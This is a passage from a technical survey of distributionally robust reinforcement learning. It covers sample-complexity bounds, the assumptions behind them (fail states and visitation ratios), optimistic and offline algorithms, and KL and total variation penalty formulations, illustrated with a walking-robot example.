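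The clearest case is a fall that ends the episode with no further reward, so the walking robot qualifies. Many tasks that reward the agent only for reaching a goal also qualify, provided the agent can permanently lose its chance of reaching it.

Small changes to the reward can break the condition. If the reward also includes a penalty for the energy used in each stride, a robot struggling through mud may receive a negative reward. Lying down is then better than walking on, so the fallen state is no longer the worst one. Penalizing the robot for repairs after a fall also breaks the condition, because the reward then goes below zero. Adding a constant to every reward would make the rewards nonnegative again, but when falls end episodes it also rewards the robot for staying upright longer, which may change the best policy. If the real robot can get up and carry on after a fall, the two-state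 example applies again.

Lu and colleagues apply their theory to inventory control. A shop orders stock each period and pays for ordering, holding goods and backlog (orders it cannot yet fill). The reward is 1 minus the cost divided by the largest possible cost, so it lies between 0 and 1. When the backlog passes a threshold, the model enters a fail state and stays there at zero reward. A real shop would place an emergency order and go on trading. The condition holds here because the modellers chose to give zero reward from that point on, which they describe as conservative.

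An engineer can make the same choice in any task with non-negative rewards by adding an imaginary fail state. This doesn't change the ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because no transition leads to that state. In the robust problem, the worst-case model puts probability on the fail state, which lowers the robust value, but the result is still a valid lower bound for the original task. In the two-state example, the guaranteed value becomes 1 + 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.44, whichever action the policy takes in the bad state. The learner can establish this guarantee from ordinary runs, despite the impossibility result, which rules out finding a near-optimal robust policy.

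This choice greatly lowers the guaranteed value in long episodes. With σ = 0.2, the worst model sends a fifth of the remaining probability to the imaginary state at each step, so no policy can have a guaranteed value above 5. In the 300-step version, the engineer's robust value would fall from 258 to 5. The trick makes sense for short tasks and small radii, or when leaving the familiar states really would end the task.

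### Small shifts that add up

Another option is to choose a set that cannot reach unseen states. The bounded-ratio set in the table is one, and Lu and colleagues prove that ordinary runs are enough to learn with it. Their proof requires the discount factor γ to be at most 1 − σ, where 1/(1 − σ) is the largest allowed ratio, and this is a tight restriction. At γ = 0.9, no probability may grow by more than about 11 percent, so the set can raise the failure rate of long strides only from 10 percent to about 11. The heavy torso doubles that rate, and covering that change would require γ to be 0.5 or less.

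The discount is needed because modest changes at each step multiply over an episode. Suppose a robot can stumble up to n times in a row. In training, it recovers from each stumble half the time and stumbles again the other half. After n stumbles it is in an awkward posture from which only one of two moves is right. This posture occurs in one of every 2^n training episodes. If probabilities may double, the worst model makes every further stumble certain, so with n = 30 the posture goes from occurring in about one in a billion episodes to occurring in all of them. A discount factor of 0.5 cancels this increase because it shrinks any reward that comes n steps later by the same factor of 2^n, but a factor closer to 1 does not.

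The same arithmetic applies to KL and chi-squared sets. Some authors treat these sets as free of the problem because they exclude next states that were impossible in training. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) states that rarely visited states do not affect them, and objects that conditions such as fail states are hard to justify when nobody knows the dynamics in use. That objection is fair, but the stumbling robot counts against the claim about rarely visited states. A chi-squared radius of 1 or a KL radius of about 0.69 is enough to turn an even chance into a certainty, and either set then contains the model in which every episode ends in the awkward posture. With smaller radii, the same effect builds up over more steps. A chi-squared radius of 0.1 can turn a probability of 1/1.1 into a certainty, so over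 100 steps an event can become about 13,800 (1.1^100) times as likely.

This matters for Ghosh and colleagues' main results, which they state without any extra condition. For KL sets, they prove that the number of samples needed is at most of order

H⁵ exp(2H²) SA / (P_min ε²),

where P_min is the smallest positive transition probability under the best robust policy. The exponential leaves room for the stumbling robot, but at H = 10 that factor alone is about 10^87, so the bound has no practical content. They also prove that the factor 1/P_min is unavoidable for KL sets. A KL set can make a rare bad outcome much more common, and the learner must see the outcome before it can allow for it.

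For chi-squared sets, Ghosh and colleagues give a bound of H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε², which has no exponential term. This appears to conflict with the example. Suppose recovery at any stage earns 1 point at the end of the episode, and in the awkward posture the right move succeeds with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.5. With σ = 1, the worst-case success rates are the means minus one standard deviation, 0.6 and 0. The worst model leads to the posture every time, so the whole robust value, 0.6, depends on knowing the right move. Any learner needs about 2^n episodes to see the posture once. Yet H and S are only slightly larger than n, so the stated bound grows only as a power of n. For large n, the bound and the example cannot both be right, and the theorem seems to need a further condition.

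### The supremal visitation ratio

He et al. measure the problem with the supremal visitation ratio, C. For a policy π, let d(s) be the probability of being in state s at a given step in training, and let q(s) be the same probability under the worst-case model for π. C is the largest value of q(s)/d(s) over all policies, steps and states. It is 1 without any model uncertainty, at least 2^n for the stumbling robot, and infinite in the two-state example.

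In a toy problem from the paper, an episode has three steps, and the first transition leads to a fork with probability β. At the fork, one of ten actions gives a reward of 1 with probability 5/6, and the other nine do so with probability 1/2. Away from the fork, the reward is a guaranteed 1/2. With a radius of 1/3, the worst model raises the probability of reaching the fork to β + 1/3 and lowers the probability of success there. The ratio is largest for the state that follows a failure at the fork, which gives C = 3 + 1/β.

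At β = 0.01, C is 103. In 1,000 training episodes, the agent reaches the fork about ten times, or about once per action, which is far too few visits to tell 5/6 from 1/2. A wrong choice loses only 0.003 points per episode in training, but 0.11 out of 0.5 in the worst case. He et al. ran their algorithm for 1,000 episodes at various values of β, repeating each experiment 50 times. As C grew, the learned policies' worst-case reward fell further below the best possible.

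They also prove that every learning algorithm meets some problem on which its expected robust regret is at least of order √(C·K). A rough argument explains this rate. Suppose the agent often visits some state in the worst case, but visits it C times less often in training. Then K training episodes yield about K/C visits to that state, and estimates from that many visits have errors of order √(C/K). An error of that size in each of K episodes adds up to √(C·K). Their own algorithm's regret grows at the same rate in C and K, so neither bound's dependence on C and K can be improved. Halving the target error ε therefore takes four times as many episodes, and doubling C takes twice as many.

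C can be very large even in problems with few actions. For each of total variation, KL and chi-squared sets, He and colleagues construct problems with A actions in which C = 2^(2A) and the regret is at least of order 2^A·√K. With ten actions, C is about a million, and with twenty it is about a trillion. In each problem, one critical state is almost never reached in training but is reached with constant probability under the worst model.

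Dong and colleagues claimed a robust regret of order √K for total variation sets, assuming that every training transition can reach every state (full support). Two later papers report essential flaws in the proof. Lu and colleagues identify a misused lemma, and He and colleagues identify problems in the proofs of two other lemmas. These flaws do not make the claim false, but the 2^(−H) variant shows that full support is not enough for a bound polynomial in H. Full support does limit the ratio C. If every next state has a probability of at least m after every action, then C is at most 1/m, and He and colleagues' theorem gives a regret that grows as √(K/m), which is exponential in H when m = 2^(−H).

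A problem with a large C can be easy. If the walking robot takes only short strides, it never falls in training but can fall in the worst case, so C is infinite. The problem is still easy, because a fallen robot has no decisions left to make. The lower bound implies that some problems with a given C are hard, but a large C can be harmless in problems that satisfy the fail-state condition.

The problem is harder when several agents learn together. In *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) show that with support shift, the regret can again grow in proportion to K. They also construct a game without support shift in which the regret is at least of order √(K·N), where N is the number of joint actions (100,000 for five robots with ten actions each). Some non-robust methods avoid this dependence on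 N. Farhat and colleagues explain that robust agents need to know the whole transition model to find the worst model near it, whereas ordinary agents can estimate their returns directly from samples.

### Estimating the ratio in advance

He and colleagues calculate C for their toy problem from its known transition probabilities. Their algorithm for total variation sets can run without a value for C, but calculating its regret bound requires one. C is hard to calculate from training data alone, because the worst-case model depends on the values of states for which there may be no data, and the definition of C covers all policies, including ones the robot has never tried.

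Showing that C is large is easier than showing that it is small. If 1,000 runs of one policy contain no deep crouch, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that one occurs in fewer than 3 runs in 1,000. If the engineer believes that the heaviest torso would cause a deep crouch in one run out of five, the ratio for that state is at least 0.2/0.003, or about 67. The ratio could be infinite, and further runs without a crouch can only raise the lower limit. To show that C is small, the engineer would need a complete list of the states that could occur in the changed environment, and evidence that every policy visits each of them often enough in training.

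Earlier methods for learning online, including Wang and Zou's, assumed that the learner already has a policy that explores well. An engineer can instead check particular states, first listing the postures or situations that the expected changes might cause and then looking for them in the training logs. A missing state needs data only if the choice of action there would affect later rewards, so a broken leg that ends the task needs none. For a recoverable crouch, the engineer can place the robot in it by hand and try each way of standing up about twenty times. This goes beyond single-environment training, since it resets the robot to a chosen state, but it needs neither an adjustable simulator nor an adversary. If that is impossible, the engineer can assign the crouch a value of zero and accept the lower guarantee.

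## Learning a robust policy by exploration or from recorded data

The algorithms differ mainly in whether the learner chooses the actions during data collection. Some let it explore where its estimates are most uncertain. Others learn from the actions of a fixed policy or an old log, and must assume that those actions were varied enough.

### The optimistic loop

The usual way to make a learner explore is optimism, which means assigning each action the highest value consistent with the data so far. If an action looks good only because the learner has rarely tried it, a few more tries will correct the estimate.

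Lu and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm for total variation sets, OPROVI-TV. He and colleagues did the same for total variation, KL and chi-squared sets in an algorithm called ORBIT. Both work with episodes of H steps, no discounting and rewards between 0 and 1. They repeat the same loop in every episode:

1. Estimate P from counts. The estimated probability of a next state is the share of past tries in which it followed, with separate counts for each step of the episode.
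2. Work backwards from the last step, using the dual formula to compute the worst-case value of each action around the estimated P.
3. Add a bonus that shrinks as the number of tries grows, and cap the total at the largest possible value.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest total.
5. Run this policy for one episode in the training environment and add the new transitions to the counts.

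Suppose we halve the walking robot's rewards to fit the range, so that a long stride earns 1 and a short one 0.5. The radius is 0.1 for both strides. Being upright at the next step is worth 4, and having fallen is worth 0. The robot has fallen in 10 of its 100 long strides, so its estimated chance of staying up is 0.9, which the worst model lowers to 0.8. A long stride is worth 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2. The robot has taken only four short strides, all successful, so a short stride is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1. Adding a bonus of 2/√N after N tries brings the long stride to 4.4 and the short one to 5.1, so the robot takes the short stride. After 100 short strides, all successful, the short stride's total is down to 4.3, and the robot goes back to long ones.

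The minimum over models accounts for changes that no amount of training data can rule out, while the bonus accounts for estimation error, which more data will remove. Both are applied only in the calculation, so the robot always walks in the unaltered training environment. But it will try any action that might still be good, including some that make it fall.

The two algorithms use quite different bonuses. The leading term in OPROVI-TV's is proportional to √(variance/N), where the variance is that of the next state's value. An action whose outcomes are all worth about the same therefore needs few tries. Because the true values are unknown, the algorithm computes a lower estimate alongside the upper one and takes the variance of their midpoint. ORBIT's bonus for total variation sets is cruder:

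2HS · √(2 ln(12SAH²K²/δ) / N) + 1/K,

where K is the number of episodes and δ the allowed probability of failure. With H = 20, S = 100, A = 5, ten million episodes and δ = 0.05, this is about 40,000/√N. No value can exceed 20, so an action's total stays at the cap until the learner has tried it about 4 million times in the same state at the same step. Anyone running ORBIT on a problem of this size would need a much smaller bonus, and the theorem would no longer apply.

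### What each assumption does in the proof

Suppose the bonuses are large enough to keep every upper estimate at or above the best robust value. The loss in an episode is then at most the gap between the upper estimate and the actual robust value of the policy. Each action adds at most twice its bonus to this gap, and the rest is the gap at the next state, which we draw from the worst-case model for that policy. So the loss is at most twice the sum of the bonuses along a run in the worst-case environment.

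In ordinary reinforcement learning, the sum covers the bonuses at states the learner visits in training. Visiting a poorly known state adds a large bonus to the sum but also reduces that state's bonus for the next visit, so the total over K episodes grows only as √K. In robust learning, the sum covers states reached under the worst-case model, but the bonuses still shrink only through visits in training. If the worst-case model reaches a state that training never visits, the bonus there stays the same.

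Optimism also gives such a state the highest possible value until it is visited, so the state does not determine the minimum over states in the total variation formula. An ordinary learner would go there and correct the estimate, but a robust learner may be unable to reach it in training. The robust learner then plans as if the worst state were one it already knows.

OPROVI-TV addresses this by assuming the vanishing-minimal-value condition. The algorithm sets the minimum in the formula to zero, regardless of its current estimates, and caps all values at min{H, 1/σ}. Under this condition, each step multiplies the worst-case value by 1 − σ, while no next state becomes more than 1/(1 − σ) times as likely as in training. These factors cancel, so the weighted sum of bonuses in the worst case is no larger than the sum in training.

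ORBIT instead assumes that the supremal visitation ratio C is not too large. Write d for the probability of a state and action at some step in training, q for the same probability under the worst-case model, and B/√N for the bonus. Adding over all episodes, steps, states and actions, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ q · B/√N ≤ B · √(Σ q) · √(Σ q/N) ≤ B · √(HK) · √(C · Σ d/N).

The last sum is about HSA, up to a logarithmic factor, because each count N grows at rate d. B is about HS, so the total is of order H²S√(C·SA·K), which is the leading term of He and colleagues' regret bound for total variation sets.

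Both proofs also rely on rectangularity, which lets the backward calculation treat one state and action at a time, and on a finite table of counts. For KL sets, He and colleagues also assume that every possible transition has a probability above some P_min. Without this assumption, a small error in the estimated probability of a rare bad outcome can cause a large error in the KL worst case.

### How many episodes it takes

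The robust regret of OPROVI-TV over K episodes is at most of order √(M·K), with M = min{H, 1/σ}·H²SA. The average loss per episode is therefore √(M/K), which falls to ε after about

M/ε² = min{H, 1/σ} · H²SA / ε²

episodes. The algorithm then returns one of its K policies at random, because it can't tell from training which was the best.

With H = 20, S = 100, A = 5 and ε = 0.5, setting σ = 0.1 gives M = 10 × 400 × 500 = 2 million, so the bound is about 8 million episodes. At σ = 0, which is ordinary reinforcement learning, it is 16 million. These figures leave out an unspecified constant and a logarithm, which is about 13 here for a 5 percent chance of failure. Even 8 million one-minute episodes would take 15 years on a physical robot. The bound also applies only when ε is below a constant times min{1, 1/(σH)}. At σ = 0.1 that minimum is 0.5, the same as ε, so the example may lie just outside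 the theorem's range.

A larger radius needs fewer episodes because it narrows the range of values. At every step, the worst model sends a share σ of the remaining probability to the worst state, whichever state the episode started from. After t steps, the starting state can still make a difference only through the remaining (1 − σ)^t. The values of any two states therefore differ by at most

1 + (1 − σ) + … + (1 − σ)^(H−1) = (1 − (1 − σ)^H)/σ.

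For H = 20 and σ = 0.1 this is 8.8, compared with 20 when σ = 0. Errors in predicting the next state matter less when that state has less effect on the total.

This reduction arises partly because the error is measured in points. At σ = 0.1 the cap on values is 10 instead of 20, so an error of 0.5 is twice as large a share of the cap. Keeping the same relative accuracy requires halving ε to 0.25, and the bound is then 32 million episodes, twice the figure for σ = 0.

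The bounds for ORBIT from He and colleagues are much larger. The last column of this table uses the same example, with σ = 0.1 and P_min = 0.01.

| Set | Episodes needed, up to logarithms | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | C · S³AH⁴/ε² | 3.2 trillion × C |
| Chi-squared | (1 + √σ)² · C · S³AH⁴/ε² | 5.5 trillion × C |
| KL | (1 + H√S/(σP_min))² · C · SAH²/ε² | 32,000 trillion × C |

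Even at C = 1, the total variation figure is 200,000 times OPROVI-TV's figure for σ = 0. The lower bound from He and colleagues does not involve S or H, so there may be a lot of room to improve how the bounds grow with them.

Here, a larger radius has the opposite effect. He and colleagues point out that a larger total variation set increases C and so makes learning harder. This is compatible with the OPROVI-TV result, which relies on a condition that excludes the problems in which a larger set leads to unfamiliar states where the choice of action matters.

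### ORBIT on a frozen lake

He and colleagues tested ORBIT on Frozen Lake, a standard task in which an agent crosses a slippery grid from a start to a goal without falling into a hole. They trained it in one version of the lake and measured its average reward in others, using a parameter to control the size of the change. The policies converged by the end of training, and the robust ones beat the non-robust one in most of the changed lakes. In a smaller test with five states and five actions, the non-robust policy's reward dropped sharply as the environment changed, and every robust policy outperformed it once the perturbation exceeded 0.6.

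These results suggest that the robust calculation helps even with realistic amounts of data, far less than the bounds require. They provide little evidence about the hard cases that C describes. In the usual version of Frozen Lake, a hole ends the episode with no reward, so holes are fail states, and for total variation sets the agent has nothing to learn about them.

### Newer algorithms and what they assume instead

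Ghosh and colleagues use the same loop for chi-squared and KL sets. They call their algorithm RVI-f and, in their conclusion, f-ORVIT (ORVIT for short). Like OPROVI-TV, it keeps upper and lower estimates. They compared it with ORBIT and a non-robust learner on Frozen Lake and the Gambler's problem, in which a player bets on biased coin flips until reaching a target or going broke. Over ten runs with horizons of 40 and 80 steps, ORVIT had the lowest robust regret and needed the fewest episodes for a given accuracy.

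For KL sets, P_min replaces a bounded C. For chi-squared sets, Ghosh and colleagues state no such assumption, which is hard to reconcile with the stumbling robot described earlier. Their algorithm also doesn't match their theorem. One term of the printed chi-squared bonus is proportional to √σ·H²S/√N. Summed over K episodes, this term alone can reach the order of H³S√(σSAK), which at σ = 1 is about HS times the regret in the theorem. Either the bonus or the bound seems to need correcting.

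**Linear features.** Counting is impossible when the state is a camera image or the action is a continuous motor command. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every next-state distribution is a weighted average of d unknown basic distributions, with known weights called features. The uncertainty set puts a total variation ball around each basic distribution, and a fail state removes the minimum from the dual formula. Linear regression on past transitions estimates the worst-case value under each basic distribution, so the learner keeps d numbers per step instead of a table.

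Their algorithm, DR-RPO, also avoids searching for the single best action, which can be very slow with continuous actions. It keeps the policy close to a reference policy and chooses each action with probability proportional to

π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/τ),

where Q is the upper estimate of the action's robust value and τ sets how strongly the reference counts. With τ = 1 and an even-handed reference, two actions worth 4.4 and 4.3 get probabilities of about 52 and 48 percent. The guarantee concerns a robust value with a penalty for departing from the reference, so a poor reference can hold the policy back.

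The assumption that replaces exploration hardness is strong. It requires every policy, not just a well-chosen one, to produce data in all d feature directions, with a strength of at least α. For example, if each feature stands for one action, a robot that only takes short strides violates the assumption. Gu and colleagues prove that the average loss after K episodes is at most of order d²H²/(α√K), though the paper's list of main contributions leaves α out of the bound. Because the features are non-negative and add up to 1, α cannot exceed 1/d, so the bound is at best of order d³H²/√K. With ten features, the extra factor of d makes the bound ten times larger, and reaching the same error bound then takes a hundred times as many episodes.

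DR-RPO was tested on a three-step problem built so that the best first action in training is the opposite of the best one in testing. It held up better than three non-robust algorithms, especially when testing differed greatly from training, and did about as well as an earlier robust algorithm that picks the single best action.

**General function classes.** Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, drop the linearity assumption and allow any chosen class of value functions, such as a set of neural networks. Their algorithm starts with the whole class as candidates. In each episode, it selects the remaining candidate with the highest predicted reward from the start of the episode, runs the corresponding policy, and discards any candidate that fits the new data much worse than the best one. A second class of functions supplies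 the dual variables, such as η in the total variation formula, so the algorithm does not have to solve a separate optimisation for every state and action.

The number of samples depends on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, D. Roughly, D counts how many policies in a row can each reveal an error that data from the earlier policies could not. For total variation sets, the bound is of order H⁵ · min{H, 1/σ}² · D / ε² steps, times the logarithm of the size of the two function classes. It does not depend directly on the number of states. The bound requires three assumptions. Applying the robust Bellman operator to a function in the first class must give another function in that class, the second class must contain nearly optimal dual variables, and the worst-case model must not reach next states that were impossible in training. Total variation sets satisfy the third only under an extra assumption.

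These assumptions rule out impossible next states but not rare ones. In a finite problem D is at most of order SA, so the bound for chi-squared sets would be polynomial in every quantity. The stumbling robot example counts against this bound, as it did against ORVIT. The likely weak point is that the algorithm controls errors on the states its training policies visit, whereas the robust value depends on errors on the states reached under the worst-case model. The stated KL bound has a separate problem, which is that it is proportional to σ² and so falls to zero as the radius shrinks, even though the task then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs data.

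**Tree search.** Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, plan one decision at a time instead of learning a policy for every state. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the strongest Go programs of the 2010s, simulates many runs from the current state and spends more of them on the actions that look best. Their robust version replaces the average over next states with a worst case around the simulated frequencies, and does the same for uncertain rewards. It then combines the actions tried in a state into a single value by a power mean,

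V = ( Σ over a of (share of tries of a) · Q(a)^p )^(1/p).

If 80 percent of the tries go to an action worth 10 and the rest go to one worth 4, the ordinary average (p = 1) is 8.8. Using p = 4 gives about 9.5, which is closer to the value of the better action.

The error in the estimated value of the current state shrinks as 1/√n after n simulated runs, the same rate as for ordinary tree search. On the Gambler's problem and Frozen Lake, robust tree search handled differences between the model and the real environment better than ordinary tree search did. Exploration is manageable here because the method can restart the simulation from the current state as often as necessary. A simulator with fixed parameters allows this but a physical robot does not, so the method requires more than access to a single training environment.

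### Learning from someone else's actions

Sometimes the learner cannot choose the actions. For example, a factory may require its robot to follow an approved controller and let the learner only watch. Wang and Zou showed that, with the R-contamination set, a learner can find the best robust policy from a single trajectory generated this way, without estimating P.

The starting point is the robust Bellman equation for that set. Let Q(s, a) be the robust value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let V(s) be the largest Q(s, b) over actions b. Then

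Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ(1 − σ) · E_P[V(s′)] + γσ · min over x of V(x).

The only unknown quantity on the right that involves P is an ordinary average over next states. Whenever the trajectory goes from s to s′ after action a, V(s′) is an unbiased sample of that average. So the learner moves its estimate a small step κ towards the sampled right-hand side:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − κ) · Q(s, a) + κ · { r(s, a) + γ(1 − σ) · V(s′) + γσ · min over x of V(x) }.

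With σ = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. For the walking robot with its original rewards, suppose γ = 0.9, σ = 0.1, and the current estimates are 10 for Upright and 0 for Fallen. After a successful long stride, the robust version moves the estimate towards 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 10.1, while ordinary Q-learning moves it towards 11. After a fall, both move it towards 2. Wang and Zou proved that the robust version converges to the correct values as fast as ordinary Q-learning, up to a constant factor.

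The same trick fails for the other sets, because their worst cases are not simple averages. Consider the earlier example with next states worth 10, 6 and 2, a training average of 7.2 and a radius of 0.1. If we apply the total variation formula to one next state at a time, the result is V(s′) − σ(V(s′) − min V), which averages to 6.68, the R-contamination value, instead of the correct 6.40. The KL formula does worse, because a single sample has no spread. The formula returns the sample's own value, so the average is 7.2 instead of 5.76, and the learned policy is an ordinary one rather than a robust one. Ghosh and colleagues say they estimate P because methods that don't are either biased or need a great many samples. Some methods remove the bias by drawing a random number of next states for each update, but Dam and colleagues note that these methods do this for every state and action, which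 requires a generative model.

Robust Q-learning also depends on the behaviour policy, the rule that chooses the actions. This policy must keep trying every action in every state, and learning takes longer as the rarest state-action pair becomes rarer. The factory's approved controller may not meet this condition, because it may never try anything unusual. Learning from a single trajectory also requires returning to every state repeatedly, but the walking robot stays down once it falls. The fail states that OPROVI-TV relies on therefore violate this requirement, unless someone puts the robot back on its feet after each fall.

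### Learning from a fixed dataset

A log of past runs lets the learner use each transition many times, but it cannot fill gaps by exploring. Robust fitted Q-iteration, which Panaganti and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns from such a log with total variation sets and neural networks or other function classes. It assumes a fail state, so the minimum in the dual formula is zero. Each round has two steps:

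1. Given the current value estimate V, find the function g(s, a) that maximises the average, over all recorded transitions, of (1 − σ)·g(s, a) − (g(s, a) − V(s′))₊.
2. Fit a new Q to the targets r + γ·{(1 − σ)·g(s, a) − (g(s, a) − V(s′))₊}, and take V from it.

The function g gives the best η in the dual formula for every state and action. This avoids the single-sample problem because one smooth function is used for many similar transitions, so it cannot adapt to each next state separately. But if the function class is too flexible for the amount of data, g can memorise V(s′) for each transition. The targets then become r + γ(1 − σ)·V(s′), which is the R-contamination update again. The size of the function class therefore affects robustness as well as accuracy.

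The log must also satisfy a coverage condition. For robust fitted Q-iteration, no policy, under any model in the set, may make a state-action pair more than a fixed factor more likely than it is in the log. Lu and colleagues quote the bound as coverage factor × SA/((1 − γ)⁴σ²ε²) transitions, up to logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.95, S = 100, A = 5, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, that is 32 billion times the coverage factor. The bound becomes infinite as σ approaches zero. This must come from the method of proof, since the problem then becomes ordinary offline learning.

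A log that wasn't designed for learning a policy is unlikely to provide full coverage. A cautious operator's log, for example, may contain no long strides. In 2023, Blanchet and colleagues relaxed the condition with an algorithm that needs coverage only for the best robust policy, under all the models in the set. The algorithm is pessimistic about both the environment and the data. An exploring learner adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, but this algorithm penalizes them because it can't test them before the policy is used.

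Work published in 2026 extends offline robust learning to continuous actions with actor–critic methods, in which a critic network estimates values and an actor network chooses actions. DR-SAC (Cui and colleagues) learns a generative model of the dynamics from the log and trains a KL-robust policy on it. *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents one method for total variation, KL, chi-squared and optimal transport sets. The method fits a diffusion model, a network that generates samples by gradually removing noise, to the recorded transitions. It then alternates between estimating the current policy's robust value and shifting the actor towards actions with higher values.

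Their method also collects fresh runs in the training environment, but uses them only to choose the states and actions at which it fits the critic. It does not train the diffusion model on the next states from those runs, so new runs cannot correct errors in the model of the dynamics. Their bounds on the final policy's robust return therefore treat the fixed model's error and the critic's error separately.

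Huang and colleagues assume coverage and regularity conditions such as smoothness. For total variation and transport sets, the formula also searches the whole state space for damaging next states. In regions that neither the log nor the fresh runs reach, the result of that search depends on how the critic network extrapolates.

The table sets out what each method assumes and what it offers in return. Bounds leave out constants and logarithms.

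| Method | Data source | Uncertainty set | Main assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPROVI-TV | Ordinary runs | Total variation | Lowest robust value is zero | Within ε after min{H, 1/σ}·H²SA/ε² episodes |
| ORBIT | Ordinary runs | Total variation, KL, chi-squared | Bounded visitation ratio C; for KL also P_min | Within ε after C·S³AH⁴/ε² episodes for total variation |
| ORVIT | Ordinary runs | KL, chi-squared | P_min for KL; none stated for chi-squared, which is doubtful | Within ε after H⁴(1 + σ)SA/ε² episodes for chi-squared |
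| DR-RPO | Ordinary runs | Total variation around d basic distributions | Linear features, a fail state, and every policy explores with strength α | Average loss of d²H²/(α√K), counting the penalty for leaving the reference policy |
| General function classes | Ordinary runs | Total variation, KL, chi-squared | Suitable function classes and no new next states | Within ε after H⁵·min{H, 1/σ}²·D/ε² steps for total variation, times the log of the class sizes; chi-squared and KL bounds doubtful |
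| Robust tree search | Simulated runs restarted from the current state | Total variation, KL, chi-squared, transport | A simulator of the training environment | Error of 1/√n in the current state's value |
| Robust Q-learning | One trajectory under a given policy | R-contamination | The policy keeps trying every action in every state | Converges as fast as ordinary Q-learning, up to a constant |
| Robust fitted Q-iteration | Fixed dataset | Total variation | A fail state, suitable function classes, and coverage of all policies and models | Within ε after (coverage factor)·SA/((1 − γ)⁴σ²ε²) transitions |
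| Robust actor–critic with a diffusion model | Fixed dataset plus ordinary runs | Total variation, KL, chi-squared, transport | Coverage and regularity | Finite-data bound on the final policy's robust return |

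## Replacing the worst-case search with a penalty or a risk measure

Deep-learning versions of these methods solve a small optimisation problem inside every update. With a KL set, the learner must find the best ν in the dual formula for each state and action it updates, so a run of a million updates on batches of 256 transitions needs 256 million searches. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one network to supply the best ν for all states and actions, and needs less than a fifth of the training time of robust fitted Q-iteration. Minimising at every update is slow even in very small problems. On a grid of 25 squares, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) took 54.8 seconds to find the robust value of a fixed policy this way, and 0.02 seconds to find the same value from a formula.

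Besides the problem of speed, the dual formula is biased when a log holds only one next state per transition. Cui and colleagues avoid this bias with their generative model, but any errors in the model then affect the worst case. Training an adversary to find the worst case instead brings back the unstable zero-sum game.

A learner can avoid the worst-case search in two ways. It can allow every transition model but penalize each one for its distance from the training model, which often gives a simple formula. Or it can sample a few altered models and give the worst of them the most weight.

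### Charging for distance

Gu and colleagues describe the first approach as a regularised robust problem, in which every transition model is possible but a model far from P carries a penalty. With KL divergence and a price β, the worst-case value of the next state becomes

min over p of { E_p[V] + β · KL(p‖P) }.

The charge counts as extra reward, so an opponent who wants a low total will depart from P only where the damage is greater than the charge. A high β therefore means little robustness. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, recommend this form when nobody can specify an uncertainty set. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.)

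The minimum has a closed form. Let Z = E_P[exp(−V/β)], and let p* be the distribution that multiplies each training probability by exp(−V/β) and divides by Z. Writing out the logarithms shows that, for any p,

E_p[V] + β · KL(p‖P) = β · KL(p‖p*) − β ln Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The minimum is therefore −β ln E_P[exp(−V/β)], and p* attains it.

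In the usual example, the next states are worth 10, 6 and 2, their training probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 5. The three exponentials are 0.135, 0.301 and 0.670, so Z is 0.292 and the penalised value is 6.15, compared with a training average of 7.2. The worst model has probabilities of about 0.23, 0.31 and 0.46. Its average is 5.09, and adding the penalty of 1.06 gives the penalised value of 6.15.

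This is the dual formula for a KL set with ν fixed at β and the last term, −νσ, left out. Searching over ν ties the formula to a particular radius. For a radius of 0.1, the best ν is about 7.3, which gives the worst case of 5.76 found earlier. Without the search, the engineer chooses β and must accept the resulting radius.

A penalised value still gives a guarantee, since under any model the policy earns at least its penalised value minus the total penalty for that model. For the walking robot with β = 5, always taking long strides has a penalised value of about 7.26. The heavy torso raises the fall rate from 10 to 20 percent, a divergence of 0.044 per stride, and the penalties over a run total about 0.71. Long strides are therefore guaranteed to earn at least 6.55 with the heavy torso, and their actual return is 7.1. Short strides never fail in training, so their penalised value is 10 at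 any β. The learner would rightly choose them, but as with KL sets, their penalised value gives no guarantee for a heavy torso.

The penalty weight β is also harder to set than a radius, because its effect depends on the size of the rewards. If every reward in the example is doubled and β stays at 5, the divergence of the worst model rises from 0.21 to 0.69, and the penalised value rises from 6.15 to only 10.35, well short of double. Within a task, a single β likewise allows large changes to the model in states where the return depends heavily on the next state, and small changes elsewhere, even if the physics is equally uncertain in both.

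He and colleagues also analyse penalties based on total variation. The opponent moves all of a state's probability to the lowest-valued state if their values differ by more than β, and none otherwise. The penalised value is then the training average with every next-state value capped at min V + β. In the example, the cap is 7 and the penalised value is 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.7. If there is also a state worth 0 that training never reaches, the cap falls to 5 and the penalised value to 4.4. The penalty therefore does not remove support shift, because calculating the cap still requires the lowest value of any state, including those training never reaches.

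On a small test problem, He and colleagues found that policies trained with penalties did about as well as those trained with uncertainty sets. The total variation and KL penalties also needed less computation, because their formulas require no search.

### Learning with a KL penalty

The logarithm in the KL formula is outside the average, so a single next state is still not enough to estimate it. Zhang and colleagues solve this by learning the average first. They define

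Z(s, a) = E_P[exp(−V(s′)/β)],

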